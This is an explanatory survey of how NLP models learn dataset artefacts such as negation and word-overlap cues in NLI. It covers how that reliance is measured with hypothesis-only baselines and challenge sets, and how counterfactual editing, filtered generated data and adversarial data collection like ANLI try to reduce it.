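# Training language models not to rely on dataset artefacts: new examples, sample selection and robust losses

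## What dataset artefacts are and how reliance on them is measured

A dataset artefact is a pattern in a labelled dataset that predicts the label without being part of the task. It comes from how people wrote, collected or labelled the examples. Language models trained on such data tend to learn the pattern, so they do well on test examples that share it and often badly on text from elsewhere. Researchers have proposed to prevent this by writing new training examples, selecting more carefully among existing ones, or changing the loss that training minimises. Some researchers doubt that balancing the data can work.

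A spurious correlation is a statistical link between a feature of the input and the label that holds in the training data but need not hold elsewhere. A shortcut is a decision rule that a model has learned from such a correlation. Artefacts in the data do not always lead to shortcuts, because a model may ignore them. Usage in the literature is looser. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that some machine-learning papers call the shortcut feature itself a "confounder", although the word has a separate, causal meaning in statistics.

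The definition of "spurious" is also disputed. *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization* (Elangovan, He and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes spurious correlations from reasonable heuristics. Treating "good" as a sign of a positive review is a heuristic because it has some basis in the language, although it fails on sarcasm. Under one much stricter formal argument, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious.

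### Clues to the label in natural language inference

Much of the research uses natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The two most widely used datasets are SNLI, with about 550,000 pairs, and MultiNLI, with about 425,000 pairs from several genres. The creators of both datasets showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label. One SNLI premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." For entailment the worker wrote "There are at least three people on a loading dock", and for contradiction "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." The neutral hypothesis was that she was selling the sticks to provide for her family.

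Each of these labels is correct, but Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found the same patterns in thousands of other hypotheses and called them "annotation artifacts" in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. To write an entailment, workers generalised ("animal" for "dog", "outdoors" for "beach") and dropped numbers and gender. For a neutral sentence, they added a purpose or an adjective, which made it longer. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine tokens, while 60% of entailments have seven or fewer. For a contradiction, they negated something or wrote that somebody was sleeping, since a sleeping person is not doing whatever the photo caption describes. The instructions may have caused some of these habits, as their sample entailment turned two dogs running through a field into animals outdoors.

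If the hypothesis reveals the label, a classifier that never sees the premise should do better than guessing. Gururangan and colleagues trained such a classifier on the hypotheses alone, using fastText, an off-the-shelf model that uses only which words and word pairs occur. It correctly labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set and 53.9% and 52.3% of the two MultiNLI test sets. Always choosing the most common label gives about 35%. Later work calls this kind of classifier a bias-only model, meaning one deliberately limited to predicting the label from the artefact, as opposed to the main model, which is meant to learn the task.

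Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same test with a neural network on ten NLI datasets. On six of them, the network beat a baseline that always guesses the most common label. The margin was widest where people had written the hypotheses (69.0% against 34.3% on SNLI). Some clues involved more than single words. In one dataset, built by swapping words for paraphrases, many hypotheses were ungrammatical, and most of these were non-entailments, so bad grammar was a clue to the label. On another, the network could guess that "Experts were sentient" was true and "The campaign was sentient" false. Poliak and colleagues treat this case differently because the clue is a regularity in the world, though the network still doesn't use the premise.

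Replacing the crowd workers with language models has not removed the problem. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave the SNLI instructions to three 2023 models, GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral 7b, and did not filter the output. They then fine-tuned BERT, the pretrained Google model used in most of the work from this period, on the hypotheses alone. (Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on data for a particular task.) BERT reached 86% to 96% accuracy on the machine-written sets, against 72% on the human-written one. The machine-written text was also more repetitive. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in the training set GPT-4 generated, where it is used to contradict the premise.

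### Why ordinary training keeps the shortcut

A high hypothesis-only score establishes that the clue exists. Whether a model that sees both sentences will use it depends on training, and a small invented dataset makes the incentive visible. It has 1,000 sentence pairs and two labels:

| | "not" in the hypothesis | no "not" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Entailment | 100 | 400 | 500 |
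| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The rule "contradiction if the hypothesis contains 'not', otherwise entailment" correctly labels 800 of the 1,000 pairs, or 80%. The other 200 are counter-pattern examples, whose label goes against the artefact. In one such pair, the premise might be "The museum is closed today", which entails the hypothesis "The museum is not open today" even though the hypothesis contains "not".

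Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over the n training examples, where x is an input and y its label:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

With the usual cross-entropy loss, a model that gives each label a probability of 0.5 has a loss of ln 2, about 0.69, per pair. A model that checks only for "not", and gives the label it points to a probability of 0.8, has a loss of −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2, about 0.50. This is more than a quarter lower, even though the model doesn't compare the two sentences in a pair.

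Nearly two thirds of what remains comes from the 200 counter-pattern pairs, but further training can reduce it without correcting the rule, because a large network can memorise those pairs one by one. Something like this seems to happen in practice. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) divided MultiNLI into six groups by label and by whether the hypothesis contains a negation word. The smallest group, entailments with negation, had 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples, so a model could get all of them wrong and lose less than one percentage point of average accuracy. BERT, trained until it stopped improving, got at least 99.9% of the training examples right in every group. On new examples it averaged 82.5%, but its worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the six groups, was 65.7%, so it had fitted the rare training examples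 without learning a rule that carried over to similar ones.

Counter-pattern examples are also scarce for patterns other than negation. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked at MultiNLI pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise. The premise entails the hypothesis in 2,158 of these pairs and does not in 261. Even those 261 are weak evidence against an overlap rule, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could handle those with a second shortcut.

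Average accuracy on a random held-out split does not reveal any of this, because the split keeps roughly the same proportions as the table. If someone sets aside 100 of the invented pairs, about 80 of them will follow the pattern, and the "not" rule will again score about 80%. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates this with pictures of stars and moons in which shape, the number of white pixels and position all predict the category. The network in the example had learned position, but test pictures from the same source cannot show which of the three a network uses. Researchers therefore distinguish in-distribution accuracy, measured on held-out data collected in the same way as the training data, from out-of-distribution accuracy, measured on data collected differently, where the artefact may be absent or reversed.

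### Tests that separate the shortcut from the task

Researchers who already suspect an artefact can split an existing test set by it, as Sagawa and colleagues did. Gururangan and colleagues did this without naming the artefact. They put the test pairs that their hypothesis-only classifier got wrong into a "hard" subset and the rest into an "easy" one. The best of the three NLI models they retrained scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set, 93.4% on the easy subset and 72.7% on the hard subset. That gap suggests the model relied on the hypothesis, although hard pairs may also be difficult for other reasons.

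Other researchers wrote new examples to make challenge sets, which are test sets built so that a known shortcut gives wrong answers. The best known for NLI is HANS, by McCoy and colleagues. It targets the assumption that a premise entails any hypothesis made of its own words, along with two narrower versions: that it entails any unbroken run of its words, and that it entails any complete phrase in its parse tree. For example, "The judge called the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer called the judge", although both sentences use the same words. For each of the three versions, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates in which the assumption holds and five in which it fails, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. They chose nouns and verbs that make plausible sentences in either order, so that a model cannot succeed by rejecting absurd hypotheses. They also required each verb to occur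 at least 50 times in MultiNLI in the constructions the test uses.

*PAWS* applies a similar idea to paraphrase detection. In Quora Question Pairs, a standard dataset for that task, only about 20% of the pairs with exactly the same words differ in meaning. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) generated more such pairs by swapping words within a sentence ("flights from New York to Florida", "flights from Florida to New York") and keeping the results that a language model rated as natural. For the Wikipedia part of the dataset, they also translated sentences into German and back, which mostly yields true paraphrases in a different word order. Five people judged each pair. Word overlap is high in all the pairs, so it is almost useless for predicting the label.

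FEVER is a fact verification dataset in which a model must decide whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, refutes it, or is insufficient. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) found that BERT could correctly label 61.7% of its examples from the claim alone, compared with 33.3% for guessing, largely because annotators had made false claims by inserting phrases like "did not". The paper introduced a test set, FEVER Symmetric, that turns each pair of claim and evidence into four. For example, one original pair has the claim that Aristotle spent time in Athens and evidence that supports it. The paper added the claim that he did not visit Athens and invented evidence that he never got there. Combining each claim with each piece of evidence gives two supported and two refuted pairs. Every sentence appears equally often with both labels, so no phrase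 in the claim can by itself help a model predict the label.

Contrast sets can test whether a model relies on artefacts without first identifying those artefacts. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts, preferably a dataset's own makers, to edit test examples just enough to change the correct label. The edits are small, so most of the original wording stays, along with any artefacts in it. The experts do not consult a model while editing, because that would tie the examples to that model's weaknesses. Gardner and colleagues report both accuracy and consistency, which is the share of contrast sets where a model gets every example right.

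What a given score means depends on the construction:

| Test | What the construction controls | Score from the shortcut alone | Score from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hard" subset of SNLI | Removes pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier got right | Near 0% | 33% |
| HANS | Full word overlap under both labels | 100% where entailment is correct, 0% where it is not | 50% |
| PAWS, Quora part | High word overlap under both labels | About 31%, the share of true paraphrases | 50% |
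| FEVER Symmetric | Each claim under both labels | 50% | 50% |
| Contrast set of one original and one edit, two labels | Shared wording under both labels | 0% consistency | 25% consistency |

A model that scores 50% on FEVER Symmetric, which is chance level, may be reading only the claim or may be guessing, and its accuracy alone doesn't show which. The BERT classifier of Schuster and colleagues fell from 86.2% on ordinary FEVER pairs to 58.3% on the new ones, so it used the evidence a little. Scores below chance are stronger evidence of a shortcut. On the HANS pairs where the overlap assumption fails, all four models that McCoy and colleagues tested, including BERT, scored under 10% in most cases, whereas guessing would have scored about 50%. BERT trained on the Quora pairs scored 90.5% on Quora but 33.5% on the Quora part of PAWS, roughly what it would get by calling every pair a paraphrase.

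Gardner and colleagues note that contrast sets have "only negative predictive power". Failure shows that a model's rule is wrong near some example, but success cannot show that the rule is right, because nobody can write out every variation. They extend the point to challenge sets and ordinary test sets. HANS, for example, tests for only three versions of one shortcut, so a model that passes it may still rely on others.

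### A failure outside the benchmarks

Reliance on dataset artefacts causes practical problems when people apply a model to unlabelled text. In *Large-scale protein-protein post-translational modification extraction with distant supervision and confidence calibrated BioBERT*, Elangovan, Li and colleagues (2022) wanted to speed up the curation of protein databases. They fine-tuned ten copies of BioBERT, a BERT model pretrained on biomedical text, to classify whether a paper's abstract describes one named protein chemically modifying another. For phosphorylation, the most common modification in the data, 62.5% of the relationships that the combined model reported on the test set were real (its precision). They then ran the combined model on 18 million abstracts, kept the predictions with high and stable confidence, and checked 30 of the phosphorylation predictions by hand, finding that six were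 correct.

The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 62.5% covers all phosphorylation predictions on the test set. The few test-set predictions that passed the same confidence filter were all correct, so the real fall may be steeper. Three of the 24 errors came from the separate software that recognises protein names, and in 19 the abstract did not describe the relationship at all. Unfamiliar text does not obviously explain the errors, since the confident predictions came from abstracts whose vocabulary closely resembled that of the training set. Elangovan and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to find abstracts on the right subject, but not to identify which proteins were in the relationship.

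In a 2023 follow-up, Elangovan and colleagues, an overlapping team, tried to identify what the model had learned instead. They built a surrogate model simple enough for a person to read, a decision tree at most four levels deep. Its inputs were the output of a word-count classifier and a few surface measurements, such as how often the two protein names occur and how close they are to each other and to a trigger word. They fitted the tree once to the true labels and once to BioBERT's predictions, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On the test set, kappa was 0.55 for the true labels and 0.73 for BioBERT's predictions. On confident predictions for new abstracts, it was 0.85. Surface patterns thus account for BioBERT's predictions better than for the true labels, as one would expect if the model relies on them too much.

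This is suggestive, but the researchers concede that a correlation between two models' outputs does not establish why either model produces them. They also chose the surface measurements after studying BioBERT's predictions on the same task, which favours a good fit. The 0.85 is probably due in part to the selection of confident cases, since the word-count classifier alone reached 0.77 on those cases but only 0.25 on the test predictions. A poor fit does not show that a model avoids artefacts, either. On SNLI, which undoubtedly contains artefacts, the same method gave 0.33 for the true labels and 0.34 for BERT's predictions. A shallow tree can pick out a few dominant patterns that someone chose to measure, whereas a large network may use thousands of weak ones.

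### Where training can intervene

Elangovan and colleagues mention work on the training examples, their selection and the loss. In the invented table, one could write more pairs for the two cells of 100, drop pairs from the two cells of 400, or keep all the pairs and give errors on the 200 counter-pattern pairs more weight in the loss. This is harder in practice than in the table, which has only one, obvious artefact. SNLI has many clues, and even the most telling words are fairly rare. Someone who balances "not" across the labels still has to deal with "sleeping", sentence length and any artefacts nobody has noticed yet.

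## Writing new training examples that break the pattern

Writing examples that the dataset lacks can stop a model from using an artefact. In the invented dataset, checking for "not" works well because only 200 of the 1,000 pairs go against the pattern. It would stop working well if people wrote several hundred more entailments that contain "not" and contradictions that do not. Selecting or reweighting old examples can give those 200 pairs more influence in training, but it cannot add kinds of sentence that nobody wrote. New examples also work with any model and any loss, and some ways of writing them do not require anyone to identify the artefact.

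Researchers use the word "adversarial" for three quite different ways of producing such examples:

- **Perturbations** are small changes to an input that leave its correct label alone. In what computer-vision researchers call adversarial training, an algorithm searches for the small change that most increases the loss, and the model trains on the altered input.
- **Adversarial data collection** means asking people to write examples that a current model gets wrong.
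- **Counterfactual pairs** are two nearly identical texts with different correct labels. Some researchers call the second text "human-adversarial" or "h-adversarial", to distinguish it from a perturbation.

Perturbations teach a model to keep its answer when the input changes slightly, whereas counterfactual pairs teach it to change its answer. A model that decides from "not" alone pays too little attention to the premise, so counterfactual pairs address its fault more directly. (Some researchers also train an adversary network to scrub the artefact from a model's internal representation, but that changes the loss and not the data.)

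### Editing examples until the label changes

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to edit existing examples. For sentiment analysis, each worker had to reverse the verdict of a film review while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker changed the "worst ever scenes" in a sports film to the "wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

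For NLI, the researchers started from SNLI pairs. Some workers kept the premise and edited the hypothesis, once for each of the two other labels, while others kept the hypothesis and edited the premise. In one original pair, the premise has a man standing on a river bank, which leaves open whether the hypothesis, "He is fishing", is true. A worker edited the premise to put him there "with only a camera", which makes the hypothesis a contradiction. Three other workers checked each edited pair, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data. Roughly 1,670 original pairs yielded 6,664 edited ones for training. Each revision cost 65 cents and took about four minutes in the pilot studies.

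Whether such edits weaken an artefact depends on which words the workers change. In one contradiction from the invented dataset, the premise is "The museum is open today" and the hypothesis is "The museum is not open today". If a worker changes "open" to "closed" in the premise, the pair becomes an entailment and the hypothesis keeps its "not". Suppose workers edit all 1,000 pairs like this, reversing every label without adding or removing a "not". The 400 contradictions that contain "not" produce 400 entailments that contain it, and the 100 entailments that contain it produce 100 contradictions. Across the original and edited pairs, "not" now appears in 500 contradictions and 500 entailments, so its presence no longer helps a model predict the label.

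Now suppose the workers take an easier route. They turn the 400 entailments without "not" into contradictions by inserting it, and the 400 contradictions with "not" into entailments by deleting it. Every edit is small and every new label is correct, but the artefact has become stronger:

| | Original data | Plus edits that leave "not" alone | Plus edits that insert or delete "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
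| Contradictions with "not" | 400 | 500 | 800 |
| Entailments with "not" | 100 | 500 | 100 |
| Contradictions without "not" | 100 | 500 | 100 |
| Entailments without "not" | 400 | 500 | 800 |
| Accuracy of the "not" rule | 80% | 50% | 89% |

The easier edits would lower the loss of a model that checks only for "not" from 0.50 to about 0.35 per pair, so ordinary training would favour the shortcut more strongly.

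Editing the premise is safer when the artefacts are in the hypothesis. As in FEVER Symmetric, the same hypothesis then appears under different labels, so it cannot reveal the label on its own, even through a clue that nobody has noticed. (Tied response pairs have a similar effect in preference data.) Kaushik and colleagues checked this with a hypothesis-only classifier. It scored 60.2% on ordinary SNLI after training on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, but 44.0% after training on the same number of original and edited pairs. Always choosing the most common label would score 34.7%.

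They also trained BERT on both the premise and the hypothesis. Its accuracy on pairs with an edited premise was 44.6% after training on 8,300 ordinary pairs and 64.6% after training on the mixed set of the same size. Training on 500,000 ordinary SNLI pairs raised it only to 54.3%. On ordinary SNLI, BERT was less accurate after training on the mixed set than on the same number of ordinary pairs (73.5% against 77.8%). The gain on edited premises is less impressive than it looks, because the mixed set contains thousands of examples from the same workers doing the same task.

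The sentiment results are better evidence, because the researchers also tested those models on text from other sources. With 3,400 training reviews in each case, replacing half of the originals with edited versions raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. A simple linear classifier illustrates the reason. Trained on the original reviews, it treated "romantic" as a sign of a positive review and "horror" as a sign of a negative one. The editors had no reason to change either word, so both appeared equally often under each label and stopped being predictive, without anyone having to list them beforehand.

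### How many pairs to add

Elangovan, He and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Human Adversarial and Affable Samples on BERT Generalization*, varied the share of counterfactual pairs while keeping the size of the training set fixed. They defined similarity by edit distance. If turning text s into another text takes I insertions, D deletions and S substitutions of words, and s has |w_s| words, the distance is

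$$\delta = \frac{I + D + S}{|w_s|}$$

Two texts with a distance below 0.25 and different labels form a counterfactual pair. Two equally close texts with the same label are "h-affable".

The researchers took some of the positive examples, altered each just enough to make it negative, and removed the same number of other negatives at random, so the proportion of positives also stayed constant. Their rule of thumb is that altering 10–30% of the positives works best. One of their tasks has 2,000 training texts, a quarter of them positive, so altering 10% of the positives means 50 altered texts, or 2.5% of the training set.

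The gains were largest on two biomedical tasks. In ChemProt, a model must decide whether an abstract describes a certain kind of relationship between a chemical and a protein whose names are marked. Moving the markers to other names in the same abstract produces a negative example with almost the same words. This targets the fault that the same group had found in its protein database work. With 767 training examples, a rate of 30% raised the F1 score from 39.4 to 55.3. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where recall is the share of real cases that the model finds.

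In the other task, which was artificial, an abstract counts as positive if it contains at least two words from one list of keywords and at least one from another, so a program can label any number of texts. On 500,000 test abstracts, a rate of 10% raised F1 from 47.6 to 62.9. In both tasks, precision improved while recall hardly changed. This would be consistent with the models having accepted anything that looked roughly right before learning to reject near misses.

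On sentiment analysis the picture is much less clear. Elangovan and colleagues used the edited film reviews of Kaushik and colleagues and trained both BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model with more pretraining. These are the accuracies after training on 500 reviews, averaged over five runs:

| Test data | Model | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | BERT | 84.0 | 86.2 | 85.2 | 85.2 | 85.1 |
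| Amazon | RoBERTa | 76.0 | 68.1 | 75.6 | 85.9 | 78.0 |
| Yelp | BERT | 85.3 | 87.5 | 86.0 | 85.0 | 85.5 |
| Yelp | RoBERTa | 78.4 | 68.9 | 77.7 | 86.7 | 78.5 |
| Twitter | BERT | 70.2 | 77.0 | 72.4 | 75.0 | 67.9 |
| Twitter | RoBERTa | 62.7 | 51.6 | 60.3 | 57.7 | 58.0 |

With 10% edited reviews, BERT gains about two points on Amazon and Yelp and more on Twitter, where the runs without edited reviews varied widely. RoBERTa gets worse at 10% and better at 30% on two of the tests, and on Twitter it does best with no edited reviews. Several of RoBERTa's averages have standard errors of six or seven points, so little of this pattern is reliable. With 2,000 training reviews, BERT's best gains on Amazon and Yelp shrink to less than one point, and RoBERTa's Twitter score falls from 76.6% to below 70% at every rate tried.

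The evidence for the 10–30% rule is therefore weak. It comes from a handful of tasks, the researchers identified the best rates from the test results, and they report nothing for sentiment between 30% and 90%. They leave open why higher rates stop helping. One likely reason is that when the training set's size is fixed, each altered text replaces an unrelated one, so the set becomes less varied. The advantage over ordinary data also disappeared as the training set grew. On the keyword task, mixing in altered texts helped most with fewer than about 6,000 training examples, and after that random new abstracts did just as well.

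Near-copies that keep the label helped little. Adding only h-affable texts to the keyword task made almost no difference, even when the training set grew from 2,000 to 10,000. Liu and colleagues (2020) report something similar for NLI in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*. They doubled the MultiNLI training set by paraphrasing the hypotheses or replacing words in them with synonyms. BERT's average over seven kinds of challenge set fell from 72.4% to 71.8% with synonyms and rose to 73.3% with paraphrases. Its average on four general datasets fell slightly with both.

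### Why edited NLI data has not carried over well

Counterfactual pairs take time and money to produce, so they should work better than the same number of ordinary examples. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tested this in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They trained RoBERTa separately on the 8,300 original and edited pairs from Kaushik and colleagues, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on the 1,700 originals alone, then tested it on MultiNLI, whose sentences come from other genres. Training on the original and edited pairs together gave better results than training on the 1,700 originals, but no better than training on the ordinary set of equal size. If editing an example takes workers about as long as writing a new one, as earlier research suggests, editing has no advantage here.

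One test adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every MultiNLI hypothesis, which introduces a negation without changing the correct label. RoBERTa did worse on this test after training on the edited set than after training on the 1,700 originals alone, although the edited set includes all of those originals. Huang and colleagues suspected that the workers' edits had strengthened the link between negation and contradiction. They also counted 42,500 distinct four-word sequences in the edited set, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary one, since five versions of one pair contain less new language than five separate pairs.

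Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, confirmed the suspicion about negation. Most hypotheses with a negation word in the original SNLI pairs are contradictions, and the share is even higher in the edited data. Presumably some workers produced contradictions by inserting a negation, like the imaginary workers in the table above. On the "false is not true" test, models trained on edited data scored 49.6%, while models trained on the same amount of ordinary data scored 57.5%. On real MultiNLI pairs whose hypothesis has a negation but does not contradict the premise, the scores were 55.7% for edited data and 63.3% for ordinary data. The edits also made entailment more common among pairs with high word overlap, the pattern that HANS tests.

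Joshi and He have a second explanation, which applies even when the edits do not add to any artefact. Suppose the premise says two children are eating a pizza, and the hypothesis says the two children are eating something. A worker can produce a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every worker changes the verb, the number words stay the same when the label flips, as artefacts also do. A model trained on such pairs learns to ignore numbers, although numbers matter to the task.

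They work this out for a linear model in which the label y is 1 or −1. Each example has robust features, whose relation to the label always holds, and spurious features, whose relation to it may change. The robust features average yμ_r and the spurious ones average yμ_s. An ideal edit shifts the robust features by −2yμ_r, to the values they would have under the opposite label, and leaves the spurious ones unchanged. When the original and edited examples are combined, the spurious features have no correlation with the label, so least-squares regression gives them a weight of zero.

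If the editors change only some of the robust features, r1, the remaining robust features also get a weight of zero. The model loses part of the real signal along with the spurious one. With unit variances and mean vectors of length 1, Joshi and He prove that its error on data without the spurious correlation is higher than with no edits at all if

$$\|\mu_{r1}\|^2 < \frac{1+\sqrt{13}}{6} \approx 0.767$$

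The edits are sure to help only if they cover more than about three quarters of the real signal, measured by squared length. This figure has no practical use for a fine-tuned network, because such a network is not a linear model with cleanly separate features, but the mechanism is easy to test.

To do that, they sorted the edits by type and trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of a single type. After training on edits that only insert words, it scored 79.3% on other insertions, compared with 74.9% for a model trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. On edits that change a negation, however, it scored 55.0%, while the model trained on ordinary pairs scored 69.3%. Accuracy on MultiNLI rose when they used more types of edit but kept the total at 1,400 examples. Training on one type does not always lower accuracy on others, though. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions, training on word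 replacements raised accuracy on several other types of edit, for example from 61.0% to 70.8% on changed quantities.

Lack of variety would also explain why the advantage of edited data fades as the training set grows. Edited SNLI data beat ordinary data on MultiNLI only below about 2,000 examples. Ordinary examples keep adding new kinds of sentence, while further edits mostly repeat the same kinds of change. Kaushik and colleagues' sentiment gains also came from small training sets, and a 200-word film review gives an editor many more places to make changes than a seven-word hypothesis.

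### Letting language models write the examples

If the problem is that edits are too narrow, a language model might produce more varied ones at lower cost. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) dropped the requirement that edits be minimal. Its method steers a language model towards the opposite sentiment while keeping the text close to the original document, which allows larger and more natural changes. In some settings, the resulting training data worked better than the hand-edited reviews.

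A generator can reproduce the artefact, because it learns from data that contain it. Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, fine-tuned GPT-2 to write whole NLI examples, each with a premise, a label and a matching hypothesis. They found that the generator learned the clues in SNLI and relied on them, so simply adding its output to the training set would have strengthened them.

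Their solution was to filter the output. For each suspect feature x and label l, they compute how far the label's share among the n examples with that feature departs from an even split:

$$z^*(x,l) = \frac{\hat{p}(l \mid x) - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Here p₀ is the share under an even split, which is one third for SNLI's three labels. In the invented dataset, with two labels, "not" occurs in 500 pairs and 80% of those are contradictions, so z is (0.8 − 0.5)/0.0224, or about 13. The features include single words, word pairs, hypothesis length, word overlap and the predictions of a hypothesis-only BERT. The filter builds up a new dataset in batches and rejects any example with a feature that already correlates too strongly with its label. At first it rejected about 85% of the SNLI generator's output, so Wu and colleagues trained the generator further to make the rejected kind of example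 less likely.

BERT improved on tests aimed at the listed features. Its accuracy on HANS rose from 54.4%, little better than guessing, to 67.7% after training on filtered MultiNLI and filtered generated examples. Its accuracy on the hard subset of SNLI rose from 80.3% to 82.8%, but accuracy on the full SNLI test set fell by more than two points. Adding filtered generated examples to the full original data avoided that fall but gave smaller gains on HANS and the hard SNLI subset.

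Larger models gained less. When the researchers added filtered examples to the full MultiNLI training set, BERT gained about eight points on HANS and RoBERTa-large gained three. On the hard subset of MultiNLI from genres seen in training, RoBERTa-large gained a quarter of a point. Both the filtering and the extra data may have contributed to these gains, since the additions increased the training set from 383,000 examples to about 744,000.

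More capable generators can edit the premise automatically, as Kaushik's workers did by hand. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, first ranks two-word phrases by how strongly they predict a label, adjusting the ranking so that very common ones do not dominate. "Nobody is" ranks highest for contradiction, occurring with that label 1,784 times in SNLI's training set and never with another. For examples that contain such phrases, GPT-5-mini rewrites the premise as little as possible so that the unchanged hypothesis gets a different label. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash then judge the results, and only pairs that both accept go into the dataset. In the resulting pairs, "nobody is" has one label half the time and another label the other half.

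Román Jaimes started from ELECTRA-Small, a compact model similar to BERT that had already been trained on SNLI and scored 89.4% on its validation set. Further training on only the 14,631 selected originals and their rewritten versions cut this score to 84.1%, because the model forgot some of what it had learned. Mixing in an equal number of ordinary SNLI pairs, drawn at random again for each pass through the data, kept it at 88.4%. With either procedure, consistency, the share of cases in which the model got both the original and the rewritten version right, rose from 63.5% to 81.0%.

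That gain is large, but the test set contains only 468 pairs, made by the same pipeline from the same kinds of phrase. The judges were also told to treat anything a premise does not mention as absent from the scene. The model may have learned to handle these phrases properly, or it may partly have learned this convention and GPT-5-mini's editing habits. Testing on HANS or MultiNLI would help to distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports results on neither. The paper shows that producing the pairs no longer requires crowd workers, but it does not answer Joshi and He's objection about narrow edits.

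### Asking people to fool a model

Adversarial data collection starts from the model's errors, so nobody has to guess where the artefacts are. Jia and Liang (2017) gave an early warning in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, using SQuAD, a dataset in which a model answers questions by picking out words from a passage. They altered each question, for instance by swapping a name, invented a fake answer of the right type (Chicago in place of Prague) and combined the two into a statement. Crowd workers corrected the grammar, and Jia and Liang added the sentence to the end of the passage. It shared many words with the question but did not change the correct answer.

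Models often picked the fake answer in a distractor sentence. When Jia and Liang added such sentences to the training data, the retrained model handled similar distractors well. But it was fooled almost as easily as before when they put the distractor at the start of the passage and used different fake answers. The model had learned to ignore one kind of distractor without getting better at understanding the passage. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) proposes inserting the distractors at random positions and using a wider range of fake answers.

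People who write freely are harder to predict than a recipe. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, built a dataset known as ANLI with the following loop:

1. The researchers train a model on existing data. In the first round this was BERT, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI.
2. A worker receives a passage and a target label, and writes a hypothesis that has this label but that the model will get wrong. After each attempt the worker sees the model's probabilities. The limit was five attempts in the first round and ten later.
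3. Two other people check every hypothesis that fooled the model, and a third settles disagreements.
4. Confirmed errors go into the training, development and test sets. Attempts that did not fool the model go into the training set only.
5. The researchers train a stronger model on all the data so far, and workers start again with new passages.

Nie and colleagues collected about 163,000 training examples over three rounds. In the second and third rounds, workers faced a RoBERTa model picked at random from a group for each turn, so that they could not exploit the quirks of a single model. The models became harder to fool, with confirmed errors falling from 18% of attempts in the first round to 8% in the second. The rate rose slightly in the third round, which added news, fiction and other genres.

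ANLI also improved accuracy when the amount of training data was held fixed. When the researchers replaced half of a sample of SNLI and MultiNLI with ANLI, RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 45.1% to 72.6% on the first round's development set, and from about 27% to about 42% on the later rounds. On SNLI and MultiNLI, accuracy changed by no more than half a point.

The evidence on known artefacts is weaker. Nie and colleagues conclude that ANLI helps with challenge sets for antonyms, numbers, negation and word overlap. For RoBERTa, adding ANLI to the other training data raised accuracy on numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%. But accuracy rose only from 61.9% to at most 62.2% on negation and by 0.2 points on the hard subset of SNLI, and it fell by about half a point on word overlap. Workers may have found it easier to fool the models with numbers and dates, which played a part in more than 30%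 of the examples in each of the first two rounds' development sets.

ANLI has artefacts of its own. A hypothesis-only RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MultiNLI scores at or below chance on ANLI's test sets, so the clues it learned from those datasets do not work there. When trained on ANLI, the hypothesis-only model scores 51.0%, 42.6% and 41.5% on the three rounds, where chance is 33%. On the last two rounds, a RoBERTa that also sees the passage does only one or two points better. Nie and colleagues attribute this small gap to the difficulty of the test sets, and note that the same full model reaches about 86% on MultiNLI. Artefacts and difficulty can both explain the gap, since the model could learn real inference from ANLI and still fall back on the hypothesis when a question is too hard.

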